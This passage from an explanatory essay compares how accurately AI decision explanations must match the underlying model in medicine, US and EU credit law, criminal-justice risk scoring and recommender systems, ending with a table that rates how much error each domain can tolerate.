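The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review its reasoning. US law also exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it would not cover the x-ray models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. In 2024, the US, Canadian and British regulators jointly published transparency principles that include describing a device's logic where this is available.

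These texts cover what a clinician can review, but not how closely an explanation has to match the model. This leaves a gap, because a clinician can review a false reason as easily as a true one. The regulators in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* wanted evidence that clinicians could use explanations safely, which can come from a user study but not from a fidelity score.

Writers also disagree about how much explanation a hospital should demand. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review of the ethical arguments, found several who would make the requirement depend on the stakes and on how much the system does without a human. Some would accept an opaque system where there is no alternative, for instance in a region with too few specialists. In the break-even comparison with an interpretable model, the loss from giving up the opaque system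 is then very large.

### Credit: the reasons in a refusal letter

US lenders have a stricter duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't meet this duty by telling her that she missed a qualifying score or that its internal policy ruled her out.

The regulation's official commentary adds a standard that resembles faithfulness. The reasons must relate to, and accurately describe, the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a credit score can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated reason.

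The commentary also gives lenders a choice of method. One way is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Another is to compare her with all applicants. Here is an invented applicant who scored 60 when the pass mark was 80:

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
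|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 36 | 6 | 48 | 18 |
| Debt | 20 | 32 | 12 | 34 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 4 | 30 | 20 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first method gives debt and late payments, and the second gives credit history and late payments. Both letters would be acceptable, and both describe real factors in a scorecard that anyone can read. The duty protects the applicant better against invented reasons than against unhelpful ones, because even with no explanation error she could spend a year on a factor that was not her main obstacle to approval.

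### The duty's status in 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once had guidance on this problem. In a 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to validate the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when the real reason was something else.

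The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it should not rely on the guidance in the meantime.

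The duty still applies, because it comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. A final rule of April 2026 changed Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the rule's three subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and refusal letters are not among them.

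The change to disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than another, still affects what a letter can achieve. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau removed the provisions supporting liability for disparate impact, although most commenters opposed the rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the change guts the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

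A credit denial letter can truthfully cite a factor that acts as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can be such proxies. An applicant who reads "rental history" learns the true reason but cannot detect the pattern across applicants, because that requires comparing many decisions.

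Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose the use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct inaccuracies. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

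Access to their data lets applicants find errors that better explanations might not reveal. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a lender had misrecorded an applicant's credit use. With access to her data, she could find the mistake whatever the lender's letter said, but she still couldn't tell whether the reasons in the letter were the ones the model used.

### Why a high average does not meet the duty

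Each rejected applicant has a right to accurate reasons, and accurate letters to other people don't satisfy it. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and takes the reasons in its letters from a surrogate with 98% fidelity. The surrogate disagrees with the model on 200 applications. In the worst case, all 200 are refusals, so the surrogate would have approved a fifth of the rejected applicants and provides no reason for refusing them.

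The surrogate and the model both refuse the other 800, but fidelity doesn't measure whether they do so for the same reasons. If the surrogate names a wrong factor for 5% of these people, another 40 letters are false. In total, 240 of 1,000 rejected applicants would get no true reason, even though the lender could honestly describe the explanation as 98% faithful to the model's outputs. A more typical distribution of disagreements would give a lower number. At 99.9% fidelity, fewer letters would be false, but the people who received them would still not get the true reason they are legally entitled to.

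Regulation B excuses a defective notice if it results from an inadvertent error, such as a clerical slip or a computer malfunction, that occurred despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. The lender must correct the error once it discovers it. Errors from a surrogate that misstates reasons for a known share of applicants don't seem inadvertent, because the lender chose an approximation knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. A court might disagree, but a lender that treated these errors as inadvertent would be taking a risk.

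The lender can detect errors in the reasons it gives an applicant more easily than anyone else can, by running the model again with better values for the named factors and seeing whether the applicant's score improves. This test doesn't prove that those factors were the principal ones. But if changing a factor has no effect on the score, the lender should check whether it matters in combination with others before giving it as a reason. Using a scorecard would avoid the problem.

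### The EU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the EU, the right to an explanation of a credit decision comes mainly from data protection law. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether this meant an explanation of that person's decision or a general description of the system.

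The EU Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract for about €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-reference company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet resisted disclosing how it had reached that result.

The court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because the applicant could not follow either. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

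The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a persuasive story that has nothing to do with the model doesn't qualify. It must also be intelligible, which excludes the model's full specification, even though that is the only document certain to match the model. A company with a very complicated model therefore has to simplify without misdescribing what happened to this person's data. The court's suggestion offers a way to do this. A statement such as "with one late payment instead of three, you would have passed" is either true or false for her case, and anyone who can run the model can check it, so the company can test it before sending the letter.

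Such a statement can still mislead if the company leaves out an easier change. Dun & Bradstreet could also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that in that case the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests. Someone with access to that information could then check whether an explanation is true.

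### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to explanation to people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These systems include those used for scoring individuals' credit and for several purposes in policing and the courts. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

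Article 86 requires less detail about the model than the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling does. An explanation of the system's role could be "the officer considered a risk score along with your file", which is true but gives the applicant no information about the score. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, and courts will have to decide how much more detail that includes.

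The Act's duties for high-risk systems will also come later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many medical devices are in the second group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so it is unclear whether people can use it before December 2027.

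In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen argue that prevailing approaches to explanation often can't guide people's actions, and that the law should not require explanations until there are methods that can. Their objection applies most strongly to approximate explanations of black boxes, and less to a tested statement of what would have changed the result, provided the applicant can make that change.

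### Criminal justice: who can look inside the score

Judges, probation officers and parole boards use risk scores to make decisions about defendants. A false explanation of a score can lead a judge to detain someone who would otherwise have been released, or stop a defendant from challenging the entry that counted against him. He may lose months of liberty, and that loss is irreversible.

How much a defendant can demand to know about a risk score depends on the jurisdiction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence for which the judge had considered a COMPAS risk score. Eric Loomis had argued that he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity because the formula was secret. The court replied that he could check the public records and his own answers used to calculate it. It ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required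 reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about their limits, including the secrecy of the formula and concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

Checking inputs and reading a warning are useful, but a defendant can't learn from either why he got his score. The judge who reads the warning must also decide how much to discount a score whose errors she can't see. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had more information, because heatmaps showed them the model's fault, but the biased predictions still lowered their accuracy.

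Idaho went further in a 2019 law on pretrial risk tools. The law bars developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information from a defendant, who may review the calculations and data behind his own score. A defence lawyer can use this material to repeat a simple points-based tool's calculation in minutes. For a neural network, the lawyer would need an expert and an explanation method, which would reintroduce explanation error.

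Glenn Rodríguez did not have such access. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release him despite his strong record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS had given him a high score. He found that an official had answered one of the questions about him incorrectly, but because the weights were secret, he could not show the board how much the answer had affected his score.

Later events rarely reveal such mistakes. If a judge detains 300 of 1,000 defendants because of their scores, nobody learns what those 300 would have done if released. Outcomes are known for the 700 she releases, but a single outcome can't show that a score was wrong, since about one in ten defendants correctly given a 10% risk will commit a crime. With enough cases, researchers can check whether the scores were accurate on average among the people released.

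Outcomes give even less information about explanations. Suppose a letter tells a defendant that his criminal record raised his score, when in fact his age did. Whether he later commits a crime, stays out of trouble or spends the year in jail would not reveal the error. To find it, someone has to run or read the model. In Rudin's comparison, a three-rule model performed about as well as COMPAS, so there is little to gain from accepting errors in explanations here.

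### Recommendation: fidelity as the share of items explained

Streaming services and online shops explain their suggestions to customers with lines such as "because you watched". Researchers on these systems use "fidelity" in yet another way. In 2018, Peake and Wang proposed explaining a recommender by learning association rules from its output, for example that it usually recommends one film to people who like another. They measured what they called model fidelity. Let $R$ be the set of items that the recommender suggests and $E$ the set of items that the rules can produce. Then

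$$\text{model fidelity} = \frac{|R \cap E|}{|R|}$$

If a service recommends ten films and the rules account for seven, model fidelity is 0.7. This is close to coverage as Dembinsky and colleagues use the term, the share of outputs that get an explanation. Model fidelity doesn't show that the film the customer had watched was the reason for the recommendation. A label such as "popular this week" might apply to all ten films and score 1.0, even if the recommender didn't use popularity.

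Abdollahi and Nasraoui used a related measure, in which an item counts as explainable if enough of the customer's nearest neighbours (people with similar tastes) have rated it. The score depends on the threshold. If four of a customer's 20 neighbours have rated a film, it is explainable with a threshold of three but not five. Abdollahi and Nasraoui also trained recommenders to prefer explainable items. This raises the score by changing the recommendations, which might be worse even if every film comes with an explanation.

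A lower standard may still be acceptable for recommendations, since a bad one typically wastes an evening or leads to a purchase the customer can return. If believing a false reason does about as much harm as believing a true one does good, explanations need to be right only half the time under the break-even rule. Customers also quickly find out whether they like a film, but not whether the stated reason for recommending it was true.

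That suggests a more useful test than either measure. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney had people rate a recommended book after seeing only an explanation, and again after examining the book itself. A good explanation should leave the two ratings about the same. Showing how similar readers had rated the book made people overestimate it, while explanations based on the book's content or the person's own past ratings gave closer estimates. The test measures whether an explanation helps a customer choose, but a shop that wants to sell more books may prefer explanations that make customers overestimate them.

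A low standard for explanations of recommendations is acceptable only when the stakes are low. A recommender that chooses job advertisements, health videos or news can cause more harm than a wasted evening, and a ranking can determine whether a small seller stays in business. A false "Because you watched" explanation is also more serious if somebody paid for the placement.

EU law requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A separate regulation gives businesses that sell through platforms a similar right to know what determines their ranking. Both rules concern how the system works in general and do not require platforms to tell a viewer why they recommended a particular film. An average measure of fidelity therefore suits these rules better than it suits a letter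 refusing credit, which explains a single decision.

### No numerical threshold

None of the rules and guidance described here sets a minimum fidelity score. Regulation B requires an accurate description of the factors, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and the AI Act requires clear and meaningful explanations. Phillips and colleagues leave the choice of metric open. A technical standard or a purchasing contract may set a minimum score.

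In credit and criminal justice, a percentage threshold would fit badly with the duty to give accurate reasons, because a rule that accepted 95% fidelity would allow a lender to give one person in twenty a false reason. A threshold makes more sense for tools that professionals use alongside other evidence, as long as the regulator specifies the test and the cases on which the tool must pass it.

The last column of the table is a judgement from the costs and safeguards above, not a legal standard.

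| Domain | Main reader | Cost of a wrong explanation | Who could detect it | Standard in late 2026 | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | clinician | minutes if she ignores it, wrong treatment if it persuades her | clinician for medical errors, developer for errors about the model | evidence that the device is safe and effective, with guidance on transparency | moderate where she examines the patient anyway, low where she relies on the model |
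| Credit | rejected applicant | months spent on the wrong problem, or an uncorrected data error | lender or regulator, seldom the applicant | specific and accurate principal reasons in the US, principles actually applied in the EU | close to zero for the reasons in a letter |
| Criminal justice | judge, parole board, defendant | loss of liberty, or no effective challenge | developer, or the defence if it can inspect the tool | varies by state, from warnings about a secret score to full access | close to zero |
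| Recommendation | customer or viewer | usually an evening or a small purchase | service provider, while the customer notices only bad suggestions | main parameters of the system in the EU | high for entertainment, lower for jobs, health and news |
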